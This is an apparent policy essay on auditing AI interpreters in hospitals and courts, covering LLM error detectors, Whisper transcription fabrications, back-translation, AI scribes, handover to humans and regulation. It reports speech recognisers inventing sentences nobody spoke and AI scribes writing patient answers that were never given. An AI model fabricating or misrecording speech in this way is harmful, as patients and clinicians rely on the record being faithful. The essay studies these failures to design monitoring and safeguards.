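The best results so far come from written translation. Popov and colleagues combined the error reports of three language models on English–Russian texts. The combined reports included 82.0% of the major errors that professional linguists had marked, and the linguists also rated as major 70.6% of the errors that the reports labelled major. When they compared one linguist with the others, both figures were 65.3%. The software seems at least as good as an expert at this task, but the 82.0% includes major errors that it labelled minor, so a hospital that followed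 up only the errors labelled major would catch fewer.

The same system did worse in five other language pairs, where it found 54% to 79% of the more serious errors. Its precision for errors of any severity ranged from 9% to 48%. Human annotators had marked errors more sparsely in the three pairs with the lowest precision, so some apparent false alarms may have been real errors the annotators missed.

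Omissions, the most common errors in most of the hospital studies, are particularly hard to detect. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement with F1, which combines recall and precision into a score from 0 to 1. On omissions, human annotators scored 0.36 against each other, and four language models scored between 0.06 and 0.30 against the humans. Stronger models might do better, but the low human score means that the human annotations are an unreliable standard for judging them.

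Detectors can also score much higher on artificial errors than on natural ones. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, asked GPT-4o to find critical errors in English–German translations. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.96 on a collection that included artificially altered sentences, but only 0.55 on an older collection with subtler errors. Critical errors made up 30% of the older collection, so a program that flagged every sentence would have scored 0.46. GPT-4o is an old model, but a hospital testing a newer one should still include real interpreting errors.

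Some hospitals may want to keep recordings private by running a small model on their own computers. In *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025), the smallest models tended to miss wrong names and numbers, which is a serious drawback for checking prescriptions.

Grading an error is a separate task from finding it. Ellis and colleagues gave a language model pairs of correct and faulty transcripts of patients' speech and asked how much the difference mattered clinically. The model matched the grade that two clinicians had agreed on in 90% of 50 test cases. Working alone, the same clinicians matched the agreed grade in 94% and 80% of cases. The model therefore graded about as well as a clinician, but it had a correct transcript to compare with, which a hospital would have to pay someone to make.

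*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether six language models could find errors, such as tenfold overdoses, planted in the work of AI agents that handle health records. When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct cases and couldn't pick out errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full record of what the agent had done and seen, they wrongly flagged between 6% and 8% and were much better at telling faulty cases from correct ones.

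The same problem would arise in interpreting if the recogniser wrote "fifty" for "fifteen". A model that checks the translation against that transcript would miss the error, because "fifty" would appear in both languages. The model needs the original audio, or at least a transcript from a different recogniser that is unlikely to make the same mistake.

Back-translation has the same limit, since it has to start from the right English sentence. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) generates questions about an English sentence and compares the answers from the original with those from a back-translation, which lets a clinician who speaks only English check a translation. On COVID-19 texts in five languages, the answers matched less often after critical errors than after minor ones.

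Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when critical errors are rare. Suppose the hospital with a million utterances has 100 critical errors, 80 of them in risky speech. With a recall of 82% and a false alarm rate of 7%, the detector flags 82 of the errors and about 70,000 correct renderings. A human would check about 850 flags for each critical error found. If the detector screens only the 50,000 risky utterances, the human checks about 3,600 flags and finds 66 of the 100 errors, or one in every 54 flags.

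That is manageable for one hospital, but the recall and false alarm figures come from studies of other tasks, and live speech would probably be harder. The auditor also has to check a random sample of the utterances that the software did not flag, because otherwise the audit will not count the errors the software missed.

The checking model should probably be stronger than the interpreting model. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labeled the Pali translations and tested two panels of language models as judges against those labels. The stronger panel gave a major error a worse score than another randomly chosen passage 92% of the time, compared with 79% for a panel of models from the same class as the translators.

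### Words that nobody said

A sample of utterances contains only moments when somebody spoke. Speech recognisers can also produce words during silence or background noise, and the sample would miss these errors. An AI interpreter could then attribute to a patient a symptom that she never mentioned.

In 2024 Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and colleagues reported that about 1% of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, according to The Verge's *Hospitals use a transcription tool powered by an error-prone OpenAI model*. The researchers judged 38% of these fabrications explicitly harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims of authority. That is roughly 4 harmful fabrications per 1,000 transcripts, though the researchers were not grading clinical harm. Fabrications were more common for people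 who paused a lot, and many of the recordings came from people with aphasia, a language disorder.

Nabla said that nobody had ever reported fabrication as a significant issue with its Whisper-based tool, which by the company's own count had processed 9 million medical encounters. The lack of such reports is weak evidence that fabrication isn't a problem, because a fabricated sentence can look as natural as a real one.

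Later tests use recordings without speech, so their much higher rates aren't comparable with Koenecke's 1%. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of an empty room (61.9%). Retraining cut this to 1 clip (2.4%), but with so few clips, the true rate could still be about 11%. On other audio without voices, the retrained version still wrote words 47.8% of the time.

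Other fixes have helped. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 2.44% without retraining. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report a fall from 86.88% to 27.33%. Newer recognisers have the problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text from 25.2% of noise recordings.

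A recogniser can also leave out too much speech. The retrained version that did best on Zolkepli's recordings without speech also deleted 58% of repeated speech, which could be dangerous when a frightened patient says "no, no, no". A hospital should therefore test recognisers on silence and on quiet or repetitive speech.

Some fabrications are easy to remove because they are stock phrases. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that these phrases recur, so a filter can delete them afterwards. Such a filter is less likely to catch an invented symptom. Existing detection methods also had difficulty with *HALAS* (2026), a collection of fabrications that people identified in natural speech. Auditors can at least include silent stretches in their samples and treat any words transcribed there as errors.

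### New versions and rare languages

A list of risky topics would miss fabrication and other kinds of error. Few people would have put pronouns on such a list before Llop's review of legal conversations. An auditor should therefore always spend part of the budget on a random sample of all recordings, even though most of them will be routine. If the auditor finds a new kind of critical error in that sample, they can add it to the list and search older recordings for it.

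A software update can invalidate the evidence much faster than a hospital can collect it. A hospital with 50,000 interpreted visits a year needs about three weeks to accumulate 3,000 visits, and longer to review them. Showing that a new version has doubled a critical error rate of 1 in 2,000 would take almost a year of visits with each version. A vendor that updates its software every few months would never run one version for long enough. The grading software can change as well. Popov and colleagues warn that the commercial models behind their best results may change without notice.

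A hospital can recover some of the lost evidence by running stored recordings and scripted tests through the new version. Reviewers then only need to check the renderings that changed, which could save most of the work if the update is small. But a recording can't show how the conversation would have continued. If the new version had asked the patient a different question, she might have given a different answer.

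Rare languages are the hardest case. If a hospital has 200 Burmese visits a year and reviews all of them without finding a critical error, the upper limit on the critical error rate is still 1.5%. Reaching 3,000 visits would take 15 years, and the software would change many times in that period. Several hospitals could pool their visits if they used the same version. Pooling Burmese with Spanish visits would give a larger sample, but the result would mostly reflect the critical error rate in Spanish.

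Checking is also harder in these languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues point out that the traditional method needs a bilingual expert for every pair of languages. Almaghout and colleagues found that human annotators agree less in languages with little digital text, so there is less reliable material for testing an automatic rater. A hospital could pay Burmese speakers to record a few hundred scripted prescriptions and consent discussions. Testing the interpreter on these recordings would find a common critical error in days, but not one that occurs in 1 visit in 1,000.

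## Whether people in the room can catch the errors

Reviewing recordings can take weeks to reveal a bad rendering, so hospitals also count on the people in the conversation to catch errors before they do harm. But a doctor and patient, or a judge and witness, normally each know only one of the two languages.

Without help, people who know only one language are poor at noticing translation errors. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 452 visitors to a language museum short Spanish messages with English translations and asked them to pick the picture that matched each message. Half of the translations contained errors. In one, "Pisé letras" ("I stepped on letters") became "Write letters", which pointed visitors to a wall of sticky notes instead of a floor.

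Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't notice any type of error, even when the English was odd, as in "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." Those who knew some Spanish noticed odd English but missed changes of meaning. Errors didn't measurably affect the visitors' confidence in their choices.

Doctors have an advantage over museum visitors because they know what a sensible answer sounds like. A doctor who hears that a patient takes insulin for headaches will probably ask again. That knowledge doesn't help when the error makes medical sense, as when "pressure" is translated as "discomfort" in Lopez Vera's example.

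### Back-translation and quality warnings

If the screen shows a back-translation of each sentence, doctors can compare it with what they said. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) lists this among clinicians' workarounds, along with watching for non-verbal signs that the patient has understood. The screen could instead show a quality estimate, which a separate program calculates without a correct translation for comparison.

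Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested both kinds of help on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help. Then 35 of them saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw one of three quality labels, ranging from "consistent" with the original to missing significant parts of it. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate and graded the clinical risk of all 28.

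The researchers used a score that rewards confident right decisions and penalises confident wrong ones. The quality labels raised it from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be chance. But back-translation did much better on the dangerous sentences among the seven for which the paper gives separate results:

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality label |
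| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |
| Cause of fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The labels explain much of the difference. Nine translations carried at least a moderate risk, but the program gave its worst label to only two and called two others "consistent". Both high-risk translations got the middle label, which means that the translation kept most of the meaning. The life-threatening one got the worst label, and a fifth of the physicians would still have given it to the patient. A hospital that compared only the overall scores would have chosen the labels, although physicians missed more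 of the dangerous errors with them.

Back-translation may also have made the physicians more cautious overall. Those who used it did worse than the other group on adequate translations, probably because they rejected more good ones. The life-threatening translation was unusually garbled, giving the diagnosis as roughly "seizure of seizure". A newer system might make fewer errors but phrase them more smoothly.

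A later study, *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), also found back-translation useful, though far from sufficient. It showed 73 English speakers 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice, half of them unsafe to share, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants correctly decided whether to share a translation 71.6% of the time with back-translation, 76.5% with a table that compared answers to questions about the original and the back-translation, and 69.3% with written explanations from a language model. Accuracy was lowest with highlighted errors, at 64.7%, probably because the highlights were on Spanish words that the participants couldn't read.

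Participants trusted the explanations nearly as much as the question tables (4.11 against 4.22 out of 5), but the explanations led them to abandon a correct decision more often (in 13.3% of cases against 7.8%). With every kind of help except the explanations, participants were significantly better at approving good translations than at rejecting bad ones. Ki and colleagues planted the errors, so natural ones might be harder or easier to spot.

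Participants in both studies were reading at their own pace. In a live conversation, a doctor would have to check each sentence before the patient acted on it. Back-translation also hides an error if translating back reverses it. Suppose the software translates "discharge" in "Call us if you notice any discharge" as "alta", the Spanish word for leaving hospital. Translating "alta" back gives "discharge", so the back-translation matches the original. The text on the screen also doesn't show whether the synthetic voice garbled a drug name.

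One advantage of live use is that doctors know what they said. If the speech recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the back-translation will show "fifty" and the doctor can object. This check doesn't cover the patient's speech, because only the patient knows what was said. For the patient to catch an error, the software would have to show a back-translation in the patient's language, and the patient would have to be able to read it and willing to contradict it.

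### Asking the patient to repeat the plan

In teach-back, a clinician explains something, asks the patient to say what they understood, corrects any mistakes and asks again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* notes that this can reveal language barriers and difficult medical vocabulary. Doctors need a check like this even when they share a language with the patient. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could recall it correctly.

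Teach-back could catch the Tylenol error from the California recordings, because the patient would say "every 4 hours" and the doctor would hear the wrong number. It is less reliable for omissions, because the doctor has to notice that a warning is missing from the patient's answer. Teach-back also shares a weakness with back-translation, since the software that changed the instruction could change it back when translating the patient's answer.

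A doctor can do the same in reverse by summarising the patient's symptoms and asking if the summary is right. A "yes" proves little. The defendant in Barcelona agreed twice to questions that didn't say what he was accepting. Asking the patient to describe the pain again in different words, or to point to it, would be a better test. No published trial seems to have tested teach-back through an AI interpreter. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, physicians corrected misunderstandings on the spot, but the study did not measure how much they corrected.

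### When the error enters the medical record

Clinics increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin (2026) tested whether two AI scribes would copy an interpreter's mistakes. Three medical students acted out five visits in Spanish and English, and the one who played the interpreter made 20 scripted errors.

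| Errors copied into the note | Vendor A | Vendor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitutions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Additions | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All errors | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Errors in the patient's speech | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Errors in the clinician's speech | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Across both vendors, the notes contained 18 of the 20 interpreting errors in the patients' speech but only 5 of the 20 in the clinicians', possibly because the scribes relied mainly on the English, which for the patients' words was the interpreter's version. The tests date from August 2025, and twenty errors are too few to rank the vendors. The vendors' totals also depend on how the researchers classified a few notes that recorded an answer the patient never gave, and they fall to 9 and 11 without those notes.

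In one of those cases, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had neither. Black stools can be a sign of stomach bleeding. The next doctor would have little reason to ask again, because the note contains a clear answer and doesn't show that the patient was never asked about black stools.

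A note that corrects the error can be misleading too. The students' script included the Tylenol error, in which the doctor said "every six hours" and the patient heard "every 4 hours". Both scribes wrote "every six hours". Rabotin's team reasonably counted this as an error that the scribes did not copy, but anyone who read the note later would conclude that the patient had received the right instruction. The same thing happened when the interpreter left out a 10-day limit on a steroid cream and Vendor B's note included it. Reviewers therefore need the recording, because the note can hide the errors they are looking for.

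The scribes might be more useful as a warning system. When the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, Vendor A's note still included it, presumably because the software had correctly processed the Spanish. A scribe that flagged the discrepancy during the visit would let the doctor ask about it. This would help less if the scribe and an AI interpreter used the same speech recogniser.

### Handing over to a person

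Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, reports that LanguageLine and No Barrier can escalate a conversation to a human interpreter, and that Opalite lets staff watch and correct its translations as they appear. These product descriptions don't show whether the handovers happen in time. In their toolkit, the SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET ask organisations to score each use by risk and define in advance when a human takes over.

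If nobody has defined that, someone in the room has to suspect an error. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested a similar decision with a game in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. The 45 participants listened to French passages, read machine translations in English, and could spend points on a professional translation of any sentence. They were trying to produce a text from which a question-answering program would get the right answer.

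Over 16 passages, participants with only basic French did not get better at choosing which sentences to have retranslated, but they tended to ask for more retranslations. Participants learned most easily to notice noisy speech and incomplete or unnatural English. Those signs are not necessarily related to how severe an error is, and a fluent translation that gives the wrong dose has none of them.

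Highlighting likely errors raised accuracy from 64.6% to 70.0% but lowered the average score from 46.9 to 38.5, because people asked for too many professional translations. (The highlights also came from a program that had access to correct transcripts, which a live system would not have.) Whether they asked for too many depends on the price of a missed error. In a four-sentence passage, a correct answer with no help earned 12 points, one request reduced that to 9, and missing a damaging error cost 6. If only one sentence is in doubt and p is the chance that it contains such an error, asking is worthwhile when

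9 > 12(1 − p) − 6p, or p > 1/6

In a hospital, the threshold should be much lower. At the telephone rates Haynes reports, a ten-minute call costs $20 to $50. If a call costs $30 and would prevent an error whose harm we value at $300,000, calling is worthwhile even when the chance of that error is only 1 in 10,000. Nobody can sense a risk that small during a conversation, so the topic is a better basis for the handover than suspicion.

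Suppose an AI interpreter makes 20 critical errors per 1,000 visits. If half of them sound wrong and staff call for help in time in half of those cases, 15 remain. Now suppose that 16 of the 20 occur in discussions of medicines, allergies or consent, and that a human interpreter handles those discussions from the start and makes a tenth as many errors. Only 5.6 remain. These numbers are invented, but they show how many more errors can remain when a handover waits for someone to notice a problem.

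There seem to be no published figures for how long a handover takes. Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026) describes a survey in which about 1 in 5 health care leaders said they would use AI immediately for routine conversations, and roughly 3 in 4 would consider it once the wait for a human interpreter passed five minutes. A nurse who starts with the software to avoid that wait will still face it if the conversation turns serious.

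Sometimes no human interpreter is available. Staff at Contra Costa Health in California told Haynes about dropped calls and about emergency and maternity patients whose languages they could not cover, even with LanguageLine as a fallback. Hussein's proposed safety tests for voice assistants include "feasible human escalation", which depends on having an interpreter available, and these patients had none.

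A human interpreter who joins halfway needs to know what has already been said. In *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (2025), a very small pilot study, human interpreters did better with full live transcripts or AI summaries, but not with transcripts of only numbers and terms. A transcript from the AI interpreter would pass on the AI's mistakes, so the human interpreter would have to go over symptoms, doses and allergies again.

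### A second interpreter in court

In long hearings, human interpreters often work in pairs and take turns, so the one resting can listen for mistakes. A court that used AI could keep one human interpreter for this job. That person would hear both languages, so they could catch a lost "not" or an accusation turned into a neutral question, and correct it before the witness answered. In the Victorian servitude trial, the second interpreter checked the evidence only afterwards.

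To catch errors in what the defendant hears, the checker would need to listen to both the testimony and the interpretation in the defendant's earphones. The judge would also have to let the checker interrupt. A court-appointed checker would be better than one side's interpreter, who has less reason to report an error that helps that side.

A checker who attends the whole hearing costs about as much as an interpreter, so the court would save money only where it now pays for two interpreters. If no interpreter is available for a language, there is no checker either. A court could review a recording before the verdict and correct the evidence, but by then the errors would already have affected the conversation.

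### Automation bias and the errors that remain

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Children's Hospital Los Angeles has interpreters review AI drafts of discharge instructions, which has cut their work on each one from about two hours to 5 to 10 minutes, according to Haynes. In the vendor's internal evaluation, more than 99% of the Spanish drafts were medically acceptable. Someone who finds a serious problem in fewer than 1 in 100 drafts may start to read less carefully, though there is no evidence that these interpreters do. Because they know both languages and have the text in front of them, they are much better placed to catch errors than a doctor listening to a live conversation.

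But people can rely on a bad translation without trusting it. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the museum visitors did so because they had no way to check it and didn't know what else to do. Warning doctors that AI makes mistakes would not solve that problem. The physicians who saw back-translations rejected most of the dangerous translations in the published examples, which suggests that people can help catch errors when they have something to compare a translation with.

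Of these studies, only the one by Mehandru and colleagues measured detection by severity, so most of the following table is inference.

| Check | Errors it could plausibly reduce |
| --- | --- |
| Back-translation on screen | Major and critical errors in the clinician's speech |
| Quality warning | Some errors of every grade, but it can miss critical ones |
| Patient repeats the plan | Major and critical errors in instructions |
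| Human interpreter on call | Errors of any grade that someone notices, mostly garbled or incomplete speech |
| Human interpreter listening throughout | All grades, in both directions |
| Later review of recordings | Major and critical errors whose harm takes days to develop, or that a court can correct before the verdict |

Combining checks helps less if they all cover the same person's speech. Suppose half of an AI interpreter's critical errors are in what the doctor says and half in what the patient says. If back-translation and teach-back each independently catch 80% of the errors in the doctor's half, together they miss only 4% of that half but all of the patient's half, so 52% of all critical errors get through. A third check on the doctor's speech could lower that to 50% at best, while asking patients to describe their symptoms again in different words could lower it much further.

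## How severity audits could govern deployment

Hospitals and courts have to fit an AI interpreter, and any checks on it, into rules written mostly for human interpreters or for machine translation of documents. Some of these rules depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Others depend only on who or what does the interpreting, so even an excellent audit result doesn't affect how they apply.

### American health care

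About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). The main rule on interpreting for them in hospitals and clinics implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. The rule covers virtually the whole health care system (National Health Law Program, 2025).

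The federal rule *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, text as of July 20, 2026) treats speech and text differently. For speech, a hospital must offer a qualified interpreter whenever a patient needs interpreting. The criteria for qualifying, which include following interpreters' ethical principles, describe a person. For text, the rule allows machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it if accuracy is essential, the language is technical, or the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care. Discharge instructions clearly need that review, but a parking sign probably doesn't.

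This scheme is hard to apply to AI interpreters. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that the rule defines machine translation as text-based, but the definition also allows audio input and output. A system that chains speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis might therefore count as machine translation, while a direct speech-to-speech model might not. Either way, the software would not be a qualified interpreter, and nobody can review a live sentence before the patient hears it.

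In an emergency, an untrained adult or a child may interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives. The qualified interpreter must then confirm or add to what that person said. This exception doesn't mention software. Family Voices, an organisation for families of children with special health care needs, summarises official guidance that lets hospitals use an unreviewed machine translation of a text while they find a translator. A hospital could argue only by analogy that the same reasoning covers speech.

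When officials judge whether a hospital has complied, they must give "substantial weight" to the importance of the particular communication. A severity audit could help a hospital show that it considered that importance, but it wouldn't excuse the hospital from offering a qualified interpreter.

The federal government's change of policy in 2025 had a limited effect on these duties because it binds federal agencies, not the hospitals and state bodies that receive federal money, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out. In March, President Trump made English the official language and revoked a 2000 order on language access. In July, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) told agencies how to respond. It urged them to consider AI translation, and to provide some services only in English.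 The department had already withdrawn its 2002 guidance, and it now suspended its language access website and promised new guidance within 180 days, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) confirmed that a court had struck down the gender-identity parts of the Section 1557 rule and that the rest remained in force.

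Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS's regulations also banned practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose, until HHS removed that provision on July 23, 2026, following a similar Justice Department rule that the Federal Register (2025) published the previous December. If an audit finds that an AI interpreter makes ten times as many critical errors in Burmese as in Spanish, that gap alone no longer breaches HHS's Title VI rules. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, so a hospital that knew about the gap and ignored it would be in a weaker position. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, notes that the change covers only Title VI. The duty to offer a qualified interpreter under Section 1557 doesn't depend on comparing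 one group with another.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) probably doesn't regulate an ordinary AI interpreter. US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's guidance on software lists translations of medical terms among the functions that are not devices, though that example concerns reference material rather than live speech. A product that also judged how urgent a patient's symptoms were could well be a device. A hospital shouldn't assume that the FDA has checked the error rate of a product that only interprets.

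### American courts

In *Machine Translation*, an NCSC guide for state courts, Spulak (2025) recommends that courts never use machine translation for courtroom interactions. Outside the courtroom, Spulak would allow it for brief exchanges such as giving directions, making referrals and finding out what help someone needs. An error in directions may only waste a minute, but it could also make someone miss a deadline by sending them to the wrong filing counter. Scheduling, which hospitals tend to treat as low-risk, is high-stakes in court because a wrong hearing date could lead to an arrest.

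The guide isn't binding, but it contains several parts of an audit. Under it, courts would name the permitted software and languages, train staff to notice when a simple conversation becomes complex, and store the software's inputs and outputs for review. Spulak doesn't propose an error limit. When NCSC surveyed state language access managers, only one of the 11 states that answered used machine translation, and only for captions in English, so the guide had little court experience to draw on.

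State rules on AI mostly concern which tools court staff may use and what information they may enter. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* summarises many of them. California's rule 10.430, for example, requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it, and Arizona's judicial code provides for a list of approved tools. None of the commission's summaries mentions interpreting between languages. The most useful precedent for an auditor is the requirement by the High Court of Kerala, in India, that courts record every use of an AI tool and how a human verified the result.

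### Europe, England and Australia

Directive 2010/64/EU gives suspects and defendants in most EU countries the right to interpreting during police questioning and court hearings. The interpreting must be good enough to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings, and the accused must be able to complain if it isn't. This standard tests the consequences of the interpreting, whether a person or a machine does it. But the directive also requires governments to try to set up registers of qualified interpreters, and it was plainly written with people in mind. It sorts documents directly by consequence, requiring written translations of detention orders, charges and judgments.

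The EU's AI Act doesn't name language interpreting among its high-risk uses. It lists AI that helps judges with "interpreting facts and the law", but "interpreting" there means working out what the facts show. It also lists AI that helps officials examine asylum applications, which could include software that interprets an asylum interview. However, the Act exempts some preparatory tasks, and its recitals give the translation of initial documents as an example. That exemption seems a poor fit for an interview in which an applicant describes persecution, but the question is open. In health care, the list covers emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for services, neither of which includes bedside interpreting.

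Under the Act's original text, these high-risk duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses on this list. A buyer needs to confirm the date in the amended text before relying on the Act's protections.

In England, 2018 NHS guidance on buying interpreting for primary care advises against automated online translation because nobody can assure its quality. Official guidance on AI for English judges, updated in April 2025, gives examples of suitable and unsuitable tasks, but the Victorian commission's summary of it doesn't mention interpreting.

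The Judicial Commission of New South Wales's *Interpreters*, a chapter for local court judges last reviewed in March 2024, ranks interpreters by accreditation. Professional interpreters come first, then those accredited for general conversation only, then people who have not sat the test. The ranking is the same whether the hearing concerns a parking fine or a prison sentence, and the chapter doesn't mention AI.

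| Rule or guidance | Does it ask who or what interprets? | Does it sort by consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1557, speech | Yes, a qualified interpreter | Only in judging compliance |
| Section 1557, machine-translated text | Yes, a human must review some texts | Yes |
| NCSC guide for state courts | Yes, no machines in the courtroom | Yes, outside the courtroom |
| Directive 2010/64/EU | Partly, through registers | Yes, by fairness and type of document |
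| EU AI Act | No | Yes, by the purpose of the system |
| New South Wales guidance | Yes, by accreditation | No |

None of these sets a maximum rate of critical errors. A hospital or court that wanted one would have to write it into its own policy and its contract with the vendor.

### Tiers and tests before launch

The policy would start by sorting conversations according to the worst mistake that could plausibly happen and how soon it could do harm. It should sort by topic rather than by department, because a receptionist can hear about a side effect and a surgeon can ask about parking. One possible division is:

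| Stakes | In a hospital | In a court | Who interprets | Reviewers check recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Parking, meals, visiting hours | Finding a bathroom or help desk | AI that has passed in that language | Monthly |
| Medium | Routine questions with no decision about treatment | Finding out what help someone needs | AI with consent, and a qualified interpreter within reach | Within days |
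| High | Medicines, diagnosis, consent, warning signs | Hearings, pleas, deadlines, release conditions | A qualified interpreter | The same day, if AI fills in |

Under all three tiers, US hospitals would still have to offer a qualified interpreter to any patient who needs one. A patient may decline the offer, but the rule doesn't specify whether software can then take over. The tiers would therefore restrict AI more than the law does in some cases, and they would not permit any new uses.

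The software would have to pass separately in each language and each tier. Testers can try it on scripted conversations before it is used with patients. For high-stakes speech, the hospital could then run it silently alongside a qualified interpreter. Raters would grade transcripts of both without knowing which is which. This compares the two on the same real conversation without putting anyone at risk from the AI's errors. It doesn't show how doctor and patient would have reacted to the software, so a supervised trial would still have to follow.

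Orange County's court in California has graded errors by severity in written translations. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* describes how certified reviewers checked 113 sections of educational material translated by the court's software. They found major errors in 3% of the Spanish sections and 4% of the Vietnamese ones, and minor errors in 17% of the Spanish sections and 39% of the Vietnamese ones. The Vietnamese translations needed far more correction, but major errors were about equally common in both languages. With so few sections, though, there may have been only about two major errors in each language.

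The court then won approval to move on to juvenile court reports, which often run to more than 100 pages and concern sensitive cases. It has sensibly planned new tests for them, since good results on educational handouts are weak evidence that the software can translate a report on a child. The published account mentions no limit on major errors that the software had to meet before this move. An auditor should set a pass-or-fail limit for each tier before seeing any results, and choose a sample large enough to test it.

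### Recordings, incident reports and suspension

After launch, reviewers would check high-risk passages and a random sample of everything else, within the deadline for each tier.

Incident reports can come from anyone who suspects an error. In August 2026 ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, extended its national Problem Reporting Network to AI errors and near misses. Hospitals and clinicians can report for free and in confidence. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they find a hazard, they alert manufacturers, other hospitals and regulators. By November the network had begun receiving AI reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

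A single hospital may see a particular drug-name error once and dismiss it as bad luck, while ECRI could receive reports of the same error from five hospitals. Each report should include the original words, the AI's rendering, the language, the software version and whether the error reached the patient. A hospital that receives ECRI's alert could then search its own recordings for the same drug and add that drug to the scripted tests.

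Such reports will miss many interpreting errors because the people in the room don't notice them. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly safety, quality and compliance leaders, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. The survey covered AI of all kinds, not just interpreting.

ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop ways to evaluate AI-enabled devices in hospitals. Software that only interprets may fall outside that project if it isn't a device, but the reporting network accepts AI tools of any kind used in patient care.

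Courts would need their own complaint system. Spulak recommends a grievance procedure that sets out who decides a complaint and how they will get a record of the machine's output. Spulak also describes a pilot in which software kept translating "court" as a sports court. This confused members of the public, who would have got little help from a complaint form in English, and the staff couldn't tell why they were confused because they didn't speak the language.

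Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's president, told a conference in November that hospitals should settle who has authority over an AI tool before they introduce it. With an AI interpreter, anyone in the conversation should be able to stop the software and call a human interpreter. A patient safety officer or senior judge could suspend it more widely. The manager whose budget depends on the software shouldn't decide whether to turn it back on.

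The trigger for a wider suspension has to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 1 critical error per 1,000 visits and reviewers check 500 random visits a month. If λ is the expected number of critical errors in a month's sample, the chance of finding at least three is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

If the software's error rate is exactly at the limit, the expected number of errors in a month (λ) is 0.5, and the chance of three or more is 1.4%. If the rate is ten times the limit, λ is 5 and the chance is 88%. Three errors in a month is therefore a reasonable trigger for suspending the software across a whole tier. A trigger of one error would suspend software that was exactly at the limit in 39% of months.

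The trigger can be slow to catch a moderate rise in the error rate. If the rate is three times the limit, the trigger has only a 19% chance of going off in a given month and a 72% chance over six months, so the hospital should also keep a running total of errors. It should also act on the first error rather than wait for a third. For example, if the software confuses two drugs, the hospital can stop using it that day for any conversation about those drugs.

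The hospital would have to repeat part of the process after an update. The contract should require the vendor to announce new versions, keep the old one available during testing, and record which version handled each conversation. Before switching, the hospital can then run its stored recordings through the new version, including every recording with a known critical error.

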